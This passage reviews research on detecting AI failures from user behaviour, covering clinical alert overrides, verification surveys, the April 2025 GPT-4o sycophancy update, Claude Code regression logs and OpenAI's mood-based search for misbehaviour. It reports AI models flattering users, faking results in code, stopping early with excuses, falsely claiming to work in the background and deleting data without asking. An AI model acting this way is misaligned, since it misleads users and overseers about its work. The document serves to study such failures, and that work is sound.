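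| Ranking method | Faulty rules in the first 20 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a rule's alerts that drew a comment | 8 | 0.487 |
| Share of its comments containing words or punctuation that suggest frustration | 16 | 0.723 |
| Share of its comments that a trained text classifier marked as worth investigating | 17 | 0.738 |

Ranking rules by how often people commented on them did worse than chance. The shortfall was clear at the top of the list, the part a busy team would read, while the AUC for the whole list was close to that of a random order. The study does not establish why. A likely reason is that clinicians also use the comment box to record valid exceptions. For example, a rule that correctly recommends a vaccine may draw many comments because patients decline it.

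This result suggests that a team looking for AI failures might investigate the wrong parts of an assistant first if it ranked features by how often people edited or exported the output. The contents of the comments were informative even though their frequency was not.

The classifier was a simple statistical program, and one of the researchers had to label ten comments per rule by hand to train it. It did only slightly better than the word list, which was much easier to make. The scores may overstate how well both methods work, because the researchers had found the faulty rules by following up comments. Aaron and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings predict which rules a reviewer would investigate, which is only a proxy for which rules are faulty.

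### Reading overrides every day

The Boston group decided to read every override comment because the average one was only 25 characters long. Each day, the team that maintains the alerts received an email of the previous day's comments, with the cranky ones highlighted. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes how this worked at the group, by then called Mass General Brigham, and at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The two organisations collected 623,270 override comments from January 2019 to June 2022.

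They also put smiling, neutral and frowning faces on alerts so users could rate them. At Mass General Brigham, clinicians left comments on 1.8% of alerts but clicked a face on only 0.03%. A frown without an explanation was useless because the team could not tell whether the user disliked that alert or the record system in general. Ratings with an explanation were rarer than override comments, but they more often concerned something that needed fixing, and they reached the team immediately.

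One of the organisations accidentally released a test version of a drug-interaction alert, which fired for every adult patient. Users complained through the rating links within minutes. The team fixed the fault within four hours, by which time the alert had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters. In another case, a clinician overrode a beta-blocker alert and wrote that the patient had "already received beta blocker". Carvedilol was again missing from the list, and adding it reduced the number of alerts by 97%.

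Such monitoring takes staff time and raises privacy problems. Staff at Mass General Brigham spent an average of an hour each working day reading override comments, and up to half an hour more on cases that needed clinical review. Some users typed their passwords into the comment box, apparently mistaking it for a log-in field, so the team had to build a filter. Others wrote messages for colleagues, such as a note that an implant was safe for a scan, but the colleagues never received them.

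A language model can reduce the time needed to read users' comments. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 summarise 3,919 comments on eight Vanderbilt alerts. Five specialists rated its summaries and those of two physicians without knowing who or what had written them. They rated GPT-4's summaries as more complete, at 3.4 against 2.7 out of 5, and about equal in accuracy. A good summary can show why clinicians rejected an alert, but somebody still has to check whether they were right.

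The method also depends on people writing something meaningful. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, found free text in fewer than 0.5% of overrides. Of those entries, 68% were nonsense such as "CCCC", which people presumably typed to get past the text box.

Without comments, a hospital can still track how often clinicians override each alert, but a change in that rate is hard to interpret. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, screened about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Overrides of one alert, about isolating infectious patients, rose sharply in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to it, but interviews revealed that the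 organisation had ended universal masking for COVID-19 at around that time.

### Requirements for a similar measure of AI failures

Hospitals are also beginning to collect overrides of AI recommendations. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) at the health company Altitude propose using these overrides to train clinical AI. They warn that an override can reflect the clinician's level of skill. In their example, an AI system correctly recommends a heart-failure drug, but an inexperienced nurse practitioner who has never started a patient on it refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. If 35 of 50 clinicians did the same, a system that treated each override as a correction would learn to stop recommending the right drug. Singh and colleagues want to infer the reason for each override from wider patterns of behaviour, but they have not yet published a validation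 of this approach. Calling the clinician the same day would be a more direct way to learn the reason.

Retract-and-reorder worked because the pattern was narrow and because the researchers stated in advance what it should mean, interviewed users promptly, and published the PPV so that others could judge and repeat the test. "Cranky comments" did not use interviews, but the researchers could check each disputed alert against the patient's record and the rule's logic, which was equally useful.

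An accounts department could build a similar measure for its AI assistant. The pattern might be that a clerk pastes a supplier's total into a spreadsheet and changes it within ten minutes. The error model would be that the first figure was wrong and the second is right. A researcher would ask the clerk on the same day why the figure changed. The clerk might say that the assistant had misread an invoice, or that a late credit note had arrived. Two reviewers would then check the clerk's explanation against the invoices and calculate the share of changes that corrected an error by the assistant. The department would need to repeat the test before using the pattern for a different task or with a longer time limit.

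## How do people check, correct and bypass AI assistants, and how often?

In two surveys, most users of AI assistants said they check the answers. Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025), in *Alignment Debt*, surveyed 411 users in Kenya and Nigeria, and 84.6% said they cross-checked answers against an outside source, usually Google. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 chatbot users, mostly students and frequent users, and 67.3% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it. Asked which outputs they always verify, 68.0% chose factual content, 51.6% numbers, 47.7% work-related output and 36.6% creative ideas, while 8.5% said they rarely verified anything. Nearly half of Pyae's respondents therefore did not say they always verify numbers, which are all that the accounts clerk's summaries contain.

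Students report even higher rates of checking for their coursework. In *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026), between 93% and 100% of the students who used a language model for an assignment named at least one way they had verified its output. However, *Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026) found that the share of students who reported no verification rose by 25 percentage points, to 32.6%, when they moved from individual to team assignments. They mostly stopped running tests, while reasoning through the output by hand stayed about as common. A drop in checking after staff start sharing work therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the assistant has improved.

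### What people do when someone is watching

Reported rates of checking are lower when surveys ask about a specific action than when they ask about checking in general. Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce*, studied a technology company with more than 300,000 employees that was adding AI-generated answers to its search tool for human resources documents. In their survey, 13 of 25 respondents (52%) said they never or rarely clicked the sources shown with an answer. This sample is too small to measure how common the behaviour is. Some of the 13 needed only the answer, while others checked it in different ways, such as comparing it with the old search system.

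*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) measured how often participants in a user study interacted with the references that AI systems gave them. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering over a reference and 12% for clicking one. Participants were nevertheless highly satisfied with the answers.

The largest count comes from *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), which analysed 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, from chats that people had shared publicly or agreed to have collected. A language model classified each reply. In 368,644 cases the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked, and 28.7% of those replies questioned the answer ("What is your source?") or disputed it. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the labels sampled from each category, but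 the study did not measure how many questioning or disputing replies the classifier had missed.

This figure is compatible with the surveys because it is a share of replies, while the surveys report shares of people. Someone who checks one answer in ten can truthfully say in a survey that they check. The conversation data also don't include clicks or searches in other windows, so if a user looks up an answer and finds it correct, their next message will probably count as acceptance. The researchers also had to leave out answers that received no reply, including the last answer in a conversation, which may be the one the user used.

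Oyemike and colleagues warn that survey respondents can also overstate careful behaviour such as verification, and recommend comparing survey answers with behavioural records. Until researchers do this for the same people and tasks, nobody can say how much of the gap comes from exaggeration and how much from checks that the logs omit.

### Habit or response to doubt?

Every check is a sign of a possible failure if people check only when they suspect an error, but if they check out of habit, only the result is informative. The two main surveys disagree on which is more common.

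Pyae argues that checking is a routine, like proofreading. People who trusted chatbots more did not check noticeably less (the correlation between trust and checking was 0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). One participant usually trusted the chatbot after giving it all the necessary data, but still always checked the response.

Oyemike and colleagues found that people who saw AI tools as unreliable were more likely to check their answers. They asked people what problems they had with AI tools, and grouped wrong answers, misinformation and missing sources or reasoning into one category. Of the respondents who named at least one of these, 91.5% checked answers, compared with 80.8% of the rest. Cultural and language problems and difficulty with prompting were not clearly associated with checking. People with slow or weak internet connections checked slightly less, possibly because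 looking things up also needs a connection, but this difference could be due to chance.

The surveys measured different kinds of doubt, which makes their results easier to reconcile. Pyae asked about trust in general, and a person can trust a chatbot overall while doubting its arithmetic. Pyae's participants described such specific doubts, prompted by mathematical errors, invented references and, in one case, a chatbot that apologised and gave way without a logical reason whenever the user complained. The headline correlation is also uncertain. When Pyae excluded five people who had given the same response to every scaled question, it became −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04, which is consistent with a modest tendency to check more when trust is low.

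There are two weaknesses in the evidence that people check AI answers because they doubt them. The most common complaint in the reliability category was missing sources or reasoning, which 19.0% of respondents named, while only 9.2% named wrong answers. Checking could also cause the doubt, since people who check more will find more errors to complain about.

Even taken at face value, the association is too weak to identify the doubters. The published percentages imply these numbers of people among the 385 whose problems the researchers could classify.

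| | Checked answers | Did not check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a reliability problem | 119 | 11 | 130 |
| Named only other problems | 206 | 49 | 255 |
| All | 325 | 60 | 385 |

Of the 325 people who checked answers, 37% had named a reliability problem, compared with 34% of all respondents. Checking is therefore almost no evidence that someone has found the assistant unreliable.

Both surveys compared people with one another, so neither can show whether a given person checks wrong answers more often than right ones. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment that can show this. Participants made decisions with the help of AI answers, some of which were wrong. When the interface gave no indication of uncertainty, their checking did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. When it showed how uncertain the output was as a whole, they reported searching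 the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. How well a check indicates a wrong answer may therefore depend partly on what the interface shows the user.

Some users check AI answers habitually, and others do so selectively. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, some participants always verified answers, while another said, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". High stakes can also prompt a check, as 38.9% of respondents reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). An analyst would do better to compare users with their own past behaviour than with one another. A check by someone who rarely makes one, on a task no more important than usual, is more suggestive of an AI failure than a routine check.

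People who check an assistant's work can also miss its errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm supervise an agent that operated a web browser. One participant believed the agent's log entry that it had put three items in a shopping cart, when looking in the cart would have shown only two. In another task, calculating how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong result despite the supervision.

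### Rephrasing, comparing models and dropping tasks

People cope with unreliable assistants in other ways besides checking their answers. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate student workers at an American university between May and September 2025. Of these, 35 had encountered fabricated output. In response, 32 rephrased their requests, 31 checked answers outside the language model, 22 stopped using it for particular tasks and 12 compared the answers of several models. These figures count the people who described each behaviour in an hour-long interview, not how often they did it.

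Rephrasing is the easiest of these for a provider to observe, because it happens inside the conversation. It also seems to be common elsewhere, since 19 of the 25 employees in the HR survey said they would rephrase a question after a poor answer. But people rephrase for many reasons. In Pyae's survey, 75.2% said they often asked a chatbot to rephrase, shorten or improve an answer, and those who did so more were also more satisfied. A repeated constraint is stronger evidence of a failure. One of the graduate students asked for a recipe that used only the ingredients at home, and the model suggested other ingredients three times in a row. A log of that conversation would include the instruction and each time the model broke it.

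Comparing models is both a double-check and a side channel. One student opened several assistants at once and compared their results. If two models give different totals for the same invoices, at least one is wrong, though matching totals could both be wrong. The user can see the disagreement, but each provider's log contains only its own model's answer. In this group, 7 of the 15 students who spoke English as a foreign language compared models, versus 5 of the 21 native speakers. The numbers are small, but a monitor that relied on such comparisons could collect more information about some groups of users than others.

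When users drop a task that a model does badly, the provider's data can make the model look better than it is. One student stopped asking for research papers because the model kept inventing them, and sorting the real ones from the fakes took as long as an ordinary search. After that, the log contained none of this student's failed searches, so the model's average performance would have appeared to improve. A count of active users would not have revealed the problem, since all but one of the 36 still used language models for something.

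A single failure can lead to several of these responses. Another student had already accepted the model's code when they tried a graph with different data and noticed that it stayed the same. The student found that the model had written a function that generated the results they hoped to see, which may well have been misbehaviour in the sense used here. Afterwards, the student went back to documentation and programming forums and used the model only as a last resort.

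### Copied output and unofficial tools

None of these surveys counted how often people export an assistant's output to inspect or correct it. Counting how often they copy it would be a poor substitute, because people also copy text they don't intend to check. *GhostCite* (2026) surveyed researchers and found that 39 of 94 (41.5%) said they pasted ready-formatted references into their papers without checking them, while 13 of 75 said they cited papers suggested by an AI tool without reading them. When they found a suspicious reference, 44.4% of respondents either verified it privately or ignored it. An analyst needs to know what changed after the text was copied to distinguish inspection from plain pasting, as hospitals can when a clinician edits an AI-written note.

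In the HR study, 14 of the 25 people surveyed still used the old search system at least weekly, even though they had an official assistant. For complex or personal questions, employees also turned to colleagues, managers or HR staff. One interviewee said, "I will not sell my house because of an AI answer." Interviewees also reported that factory workers, some of whom had no laptop, relied on managers and local HR staff. Ali and colleagues point out that such workers can be missing from the usage figures. Their absence is evidence that the tool did not suit them, but since they did not use it, they had no wrong answers to report.

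Unapproved chatbots are a side channel on a much larger scale. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in which 58% of employees regularly used AI tools for work. Of those, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. In the same study, 44% admitted to using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used AI.

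These figures cannot show how many people had tried an official assistant and left because it failed. Some employers provide no assistant, and others forbid uses that employees want. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, describes three people who used AI on personal laptops instead of their work devices. Participants did not want to lose the productivity they gained from AI. One who was allowed to use it described the work to the employer only vaguely, for fear of new restrictions. Unapproved use would be better evidence of a failure if staff had an official assistant for the same task and had recently stopped using it.

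### Do rule files record past failures?

Developers' instruction files for coding agents are more durable evidence, because a rule stays in the file after the conversation that prompted it has ended. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026), the study mentioned earlier, covers 7,310 rules from 83 open-source projects. Most were ordinary project guidance. About 26% concerned how to write the code, and another 26% concerned workflow and project management. Only 11% governed the AI's own conduct, for example by telling it not to speculate without clear evidence.

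Of the 99 developers surveyed, 77.8% selected correcting AI errors as a reason for changing rules, but when the researchers classified 511 actual changes, they judged only 32 (6.3%) to be corrections. Part of the gap arises because the first figure includes any developer who has corrected even one error, while the second is a share of all the changes classified. The researchers also had to infer the reason for each change from the wording of the rule, the developer's note and the other files changed with it. They could easily have mistaken a prohibition added without explanation after an AI error for a routine addition.

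Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, traced 247,694 instructions in 1,867 code repositories and found that only 0.9% recorded why someone had added them. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, and the older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it. Chakrabarti attributes this to maintainers forgetting what a rule was for and being afraid to remove it. Copying also makes a rule's origin harder to trace. In the survey by Cai and colleagues, 38% of developers said they adapted rules from other projects or templates, and 72% had an AI generate rules that they then refined.

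Many failures never produce a rule. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) records 118 failures by AI agents in one personal repository, nearly all within six weeks. Of these, 23 led to a new or edited written rule and 38 to an automated check or another change in code. The other 57 led only to a correction of the affected document. Someone who read the rules would therefore have found signs of at most a fifth of the recorded failures, even though the repository's policy was to turn every mistake likely to recur into a rule or a check. The record also left out minor mistakes that the author had corrected in conversation.

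A rule can also remain in place after the fault that prompted it is gone. One of the 23 rules required agents to read the newest log entry before quoting a decision, because an agent had once quoted a decision that a later entry reversed. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi removed the rule and repeated the task three times with a newer model, which read the newest entry every time. Three runs cannot prove that the fault is gone, and the original incidents involved different models. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends noting beside each rule which model version prompted it and when to test it again. A provider that found such a note would at least know which model to investigate.

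## Has users' behaviour exposed AI failures that tests missed?

At least twice, users have noticed faults that the providers' tests missed, first in ChatGPT in April 2025 and then in the coding agent Claude Code in early 2026. Most of these users complained openly instead of quietly correcting the output, but some Claude Code users also counted their own corrections and workarounds. OpenAI has since searched ordinary conversations for signs of frustration that might point to other failures.

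### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it praised almost any idea and supported delusions.

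Before launching the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which tested the model on set questions about subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good, as did those of an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between paired answers and their patterns of use. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy.

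Only the expert testers gave any warning. These are experienced staff who talk to each new model before launch, in what OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some said that this model "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against favourable numbers and launched the update because the users in the trial had liked it.

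Ratings were a poor test for this fault because people often like to hear that they are right. Ratings may also have helped cause it, because OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used to train this update. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI then used the same kind of rating in the A/B test, so the test was likely to favour the trait that training had encouraged.

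An immediate rating also misses any regret the user feels later. Someone may enjoy reading that their business plan is brilliant and discover only months later that it was not. In its first, shorter explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

After the release, OpenAI spent two days monitoring early use and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a provider gives a model) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

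Some of the most damaging public examples came from people who were testing the model. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger. ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". A staged request cannot show how often the model gave such answers to people who were really ill. But the danger was obvious to anyone who read the reply, and an average of thousands of ratings would have hidden it.

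OpenAI does not say how it weighed complaints against changes in use, and nothing in its account suggests that workarounds played a part. The company decided to test future models for sycophancy before release and committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions, even when A/B results look good.

### One user's Claude Code logs

Anthropic's Claude Code left much more detailed evidence, because it saves a record of each session on the user's computer. On 2 April 2026, Stella Laurenzo filed a public bug report on GitHub titled "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates", according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports that readers used a link on LinkedIn to trace the account to Laurenzo, the chipmaker's senior director of AI.

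The full text is also available from benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. The developer Ben Vanik supplied the logs and had Claude itself analyse them and write the report. The logs cover 6,852 sessions on four projects from 30 January to 1 April and include 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading a file, editing it or running a command). Three of the measures changed as follows:

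| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | Edits to files the agent had not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

The first two measures describe how Claude worked. A careful programmer reads a file, and others that depend on it, before changing anything, and Claude was doing less of this. The third measures how often the user pressed Escape to stop Claude in the middle of a task, and this rate reached 11.4 between 24 March and 1 April. The share of the user's messages showing signs of frustration also rose, from 5.8% before 8 March to 9.8% afterwards.

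Interruptions resemble the cancelled orders that hospitals learned to search for, but nobody has validated them by interviewing users soon afterwards, as Adelman and colleagues did for orders. The Claude Code report treats each interruption as a correction, but people also interrupt an agent because they have changed their minds. Someone who has begun to distrust an agent also watches it more closely and catches more of its mistakes.

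The baseline is also weak, because most of the January logs were lost and the percentages imply that Claude made only about 1,160 edits in the first period, compared with about 14,900 between 8 and 23 March. Files read per edit had already fallen from 21.8 in the last days of January to 6.3 in the first week of February, which the report counts as part of the "good" period. Such a large drop while the user was satisfied suggests that the ratio depends heavily on the kind of work.

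### A script that caught excuses

Claude had been stopping before it finished, asking for permission to continue and blaming errors on earlier code. Vanik wrote a script as a workaround. Whenever Claude was about to stop, the script searched Claude's last message for phrases such as "good stopping point", "should I continue" and "not caused by my changes". If it found one, it blocked the stop and told Claude to carry on. According to the report, the script intervened 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before then.

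That zero is almost certainly an artefact. The report gives no installation date for the script, but according to the report, Vanik added every phrase after a specific incident and the script was unnecessary during the good period, so it could not have been running in its present form before the incidents began. The first entries in its log, eight on 8 March, may mark the day the script started running rather than the day Claude got worse. A fair comparison would search Claude's messages from before 8 March for the same phrases. The surviving logs would have allowed this, but the report contains no such search.

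The 173 interventions are also hard to interpret. The counts for each kind of excuse add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176, but the script's rules are a bigger problem. The script reacts to "pre-existing", "known issue" or "getting long" wherever they appear, so it counts a truthful remark that a bug is pre-existing as an evasion. Vanik assumed that no such remark could be true, and the script's standard reply to Claude is that nothing is pre-existing because all the tests passed before it started. Without a hand-checked sample, the share of interventions that caught real evasions is unknown.

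A raw count also depends on the amount of work, which varied widely. Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time in February and five to ten or more in early March, then gave up parallel sessions after 8 March. The report does not adjust the script's count for these changes.

Vanik suggested that Anthropic could watch for similar corrections, such as "you're not done", across all its users as an early warning. This is a better use for the script than the comparison with February. If the list of phrases stayed fixed and corrections were counted per session, a sudden rise would be worth investigating even if many of the alarms were false. For example, the script logged 43 interventions on 18 March, compared with 14 the day before.

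### Anthropic's first replies

The report attributed the decline to reduced thinking, the reasoning text that the model generates before it acts. Anthropic had begun hiding this text from users in early March, and the report claimed that quality fell at the same time. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on 6 April in StanAngeloff's *Issue* thread on the forum Hacker News. He wrote that the change affected only the display, and that anyone analysing saved logs would wrongly conclude that the thinking had gone.

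Cherny named two other changes that could have mattered. On 9 February Claude Code had adopted adaptive thinking, in which the model sets how long it reasons on each turn. On 3 March, by Cherny's dating, the default effort setting had dropped from high to medium. Anthropic had announced this in a dialog box, and users could switch back to high. Cherny considered the complaint "a fairly clear default effort issue", and Anthropic closed it.

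Several users objected that they had been using high effort all along. One of them, JamesSwift, sent Anthropic five conversations through the product's bug-report command. Within hours Cherny had read them and confirmed from Anthropic's data that every request had used high effort. On the turns where Claude had invented facts, including a version number and a list of software packages, it had done no reasoning. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny now suspected that adaptive thinking was giving too little reasoning to some turns, and suggested turning it off in the meantime.

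A user picked out the five conversations because they went wrong, so they cannot show how common the fault was. They did rule out the default setting as the cause of these errors, which the totals from 6,852 sessions had not. Anthropic could compare each invented fact with a record of what the model had done on that turn, much as Aaron and colleagues compared clinicians' angry comments with the rules behind the alerts.

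### Three faults that passed the tests

On 23 April Anthropic published a fuller explanation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, in which it traced the complaints to three separate changes in the software around the model.

| Introduced | Change | Effect | Undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Lower default effort, to shorten long delays | Less reasoning, and answers that users found less intelligent | 7 April |
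| 26 March | Deletion of old reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour, which a bug repeated on every later turn | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool | 10 April |
| 16 April | An instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 in a final answer | Worse code | 20 April |

Each change passed testing for a different reason. Anthropic's evaluations of the effort setting had shown slightly lower performance and much shorter delays, but they could not measure how much customers would mind the lower performance. Anthropic judged this a good trade until users' complaints persuaded it otherwise.

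The bug of 26 March got past human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only when someone returned to a session after a long break, which tests seldom simulate. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company, one of them by suppressing it in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

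Anthropic had tested the word limits internally for several weeks and seen no sign of harm. After the complaints, it ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction immediately.

Anthropic had started looking into complaints in early March, but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's use initially reproduced the problems. The three changes affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline.

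StanAngeloff noted that an outside benchmark, a public tracker of Claude Code's performance, also showed nothing unusual in early April. Another commenter pointed out that its results seemed to begin only after mid-February, and that the uncertainty range for its daily score ran from about 42% to 69%. With a range that wide, nobody could have detected a drop of a few percentage points from a single day's score.

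### Were the Claude Code users right?

Users who complained were right that something had failed. Anthropic confirmed three faults and credited their discovery to people who had used its feedback command or posted examples it could reproduce. Willison (2026) likewise concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems", though in the surrounding software rather than the models.

Anthropic's explanation shows that Claude Code had faults that spring, but not that they caused the decline in Vanik's logs. The logs end on 1 April, only six days after Anthropic introduced the bug and two weeks before it added the word limits. In the Hacker News thread, the report's author described using maximum effort with adaptive thinking switched off. If those settings applied throughout, the lower default effort introduced on 4 March would not have affected these sessions either.

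Not every user noticed a problem. One commenter's team always had Claude research and plan before it edited anything, and the commenter thought this explained why they had seen no decline. If so, the habit protected them from the fault but also kept them from discovering it. InfoQ (2026) reports that Reddit users had also noticed Claude Code passing more subtasks to a cheaper model, Haiku, and Anthropic's explanation does not cover this change.

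The evidence on **when it failed** is mixed. Complaints in early March fit the change to the default effort, and later reports of forgetfulness fit the bug. But Laurenzo's heading refers to February updates, and the steepest fall in reading after the first week of February was from 5.2 files per edit in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the next week, more than two weeks before the first of the three faults.

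Adaptive thinking was introduced on 9 February, which is closer in time. Cherny's reading of the five conversations makes it a plausible cause of some users' problems, and one commenter in a later copy of the *Issue* thread found that switching it off roughly restored pre-March performance. JamesSwift's first glaring error came on 20 March, at high effort and six days before the bug, so neither of the first two faults explains it. Anthropic did not mention adaptive thinking in its account of 23 April. Either these users were mistaken about the timing or Anthropic has not publicly explained everything that went wrong.

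The rate of interruptions roughly tripled after early March and nearly doubled again in the last week of the month, which fits Anthropic's dates better than the reading ratio does. But by then Vanik was again supervising one session at a time and had good reason to be suspicious, so closer watching may explain part of the rise.

Users were less reliable in explaining why it failed. The report's own estimates contradict its theory about hidden thinking. It inferred the length of Claude's reasoning from a digital signature attached to each block of text, which correlated closely with length where both were visible. By this measure, the typical block shrank from about 2,200 characters to about 560 by the first days of March, with most of the shortening in February. It was about 600 characters after Anthropic had hidden all of the reasoning.

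The report also argued that Anthropic was rationing Claude's reasoning when its computers were busy. If so, Claude should have reasoned more outside American working hours. But between 8 March and 1 April it reasoned less outside those hours, with a median of about 485 characters compared with 589 during them. The report acknowledged that this went against the hypothesis, but still took the irregular hourly pattern as evidence of rationing.

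Still, users were broadly right to suspect a problem with Claude's reasoning. One confirmed fault reduced that reasoning, and another made Claude lose it. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models, although it deliberately gave up a little quality for speed when it lowered the default effort setting. Fortune (2026) reported on 14 April that many developers blamed changes Anthropic had made quietly, while a spokesperson pointed out that the lower effort setting was in the published list of updates. Ten days later, another Fortune article (2026) described users who had felt "gaslit" by the company's first responses, and some who had cancelled their subscriptions.

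These users could describe the symptoms well because they saw them every day. They could not see which settings Anthropic had changed, or for whom, so they guessed. Clinicians who complained about alerts were better able to identify a cause because they could compare the alert with the patient's record.

### Searching for conversations that turn sour

Frustration is easier for a provider to study than a private workaround, because it appears in the conversation. One commenter in the *Issue* thread, a data scientist, used AI models to assess 118 conversations with Claude and found signs of frustration at the end of 43% of them, most often over wrong answers. All the conversations were from after 6 March, so they could not show whether things had got worse. The models also wrongly rated the user as "furious" in sessions that contained only mock arguments with a feature called buddy, and the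 data scientist had to remove those sessions.

OpenAI has tried a similar approach on a far larger scale. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used reasoning models to review past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it. The models looked for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, checked whether ChatGPT had done anything wrong that might have caused the change, and quoted the evidence. They then grouped the problems into common themes. OpenAI did not use these results to train ChatGPT to keep users cheerful. Such training could have encouraged more flattery.

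Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's guidelines for how its models should behave. Some examples are clear cases of misbehaviour. In one, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times, although it could not do either. The user waited for hours, asked it to hurry and grew frustrated before it admitted this.

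In another case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either particular cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and reported, with surprise and annoyance, that all the data was gone. That reaction revealed a misunderstanding that a reviewer who saw only the request and the code might well have missed.

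The examples also include problems that no single answer would reveal. In one, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row by asking whether the user wanted it to continue, instead of taking the obvious next step, until the user told it to stop.

In another case, the link between mood and failure was partly luck. A user asked ChatGPT to polish increasingly desperate messages asking another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. ChatGPT had earlier advised against asking for money but then complied. The judge noticed the conversation because the messages expressed distress, not because ChatGPT had upset the user. Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch" and thinks the user probably violated OpenAI's usage policies, rather than the model violating the Model Spec.

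### What a doubled rate means

A doubled rate helps someone decide which conversations to read first, since the same amount of reading will turn up about twice as many violations. It does not mean that most unhappy conversations contain a violation. That depends on the underlying rates, which Sheahan does not publish.

Suppose the user's mood worsens in 1,000 of 10,000 conversations, and 1% of the other 9,000 contain a violation. If violations are twice as common when the user's mood worsens, 20 of the 1,000 conversations would contain one. If the rate in the other 9,000 were 20% instead, 400 of the 1,000 would. OpenAI's result is compatible with either case.

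In both of these invented cases, more than four-fifths of all violations would occur in conversations where the mood did not worsen. At the lower rate, 90 violations would occur in those conversations and 20 in the ones where it did. A search based on mood can therefore find examples of a failure without showing how widespread it is. It would also work poorly for the GPT-4o case, since praise tends to improve a user's mood.

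The doubling doesn't show that the violations caused the unhappiness, either. Long conversations give ChatGPT more chances to make a mistake and the user more time to become tired or annoyed. Users discussing a painful subject may become sadder whatever ChatGPT does, and users may be angry when it correctly refuses a request. Sheahan does not report a comparison of conversations matched for length and subject.

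The users' reactions might also have influenced the judges. A judge that reads an angry reply may look harder for a fault in the answer before it, and find one it would have overlooked in a friendly conversation. Sheahan does not say whether the judges could see these reactions when they assessed violations.

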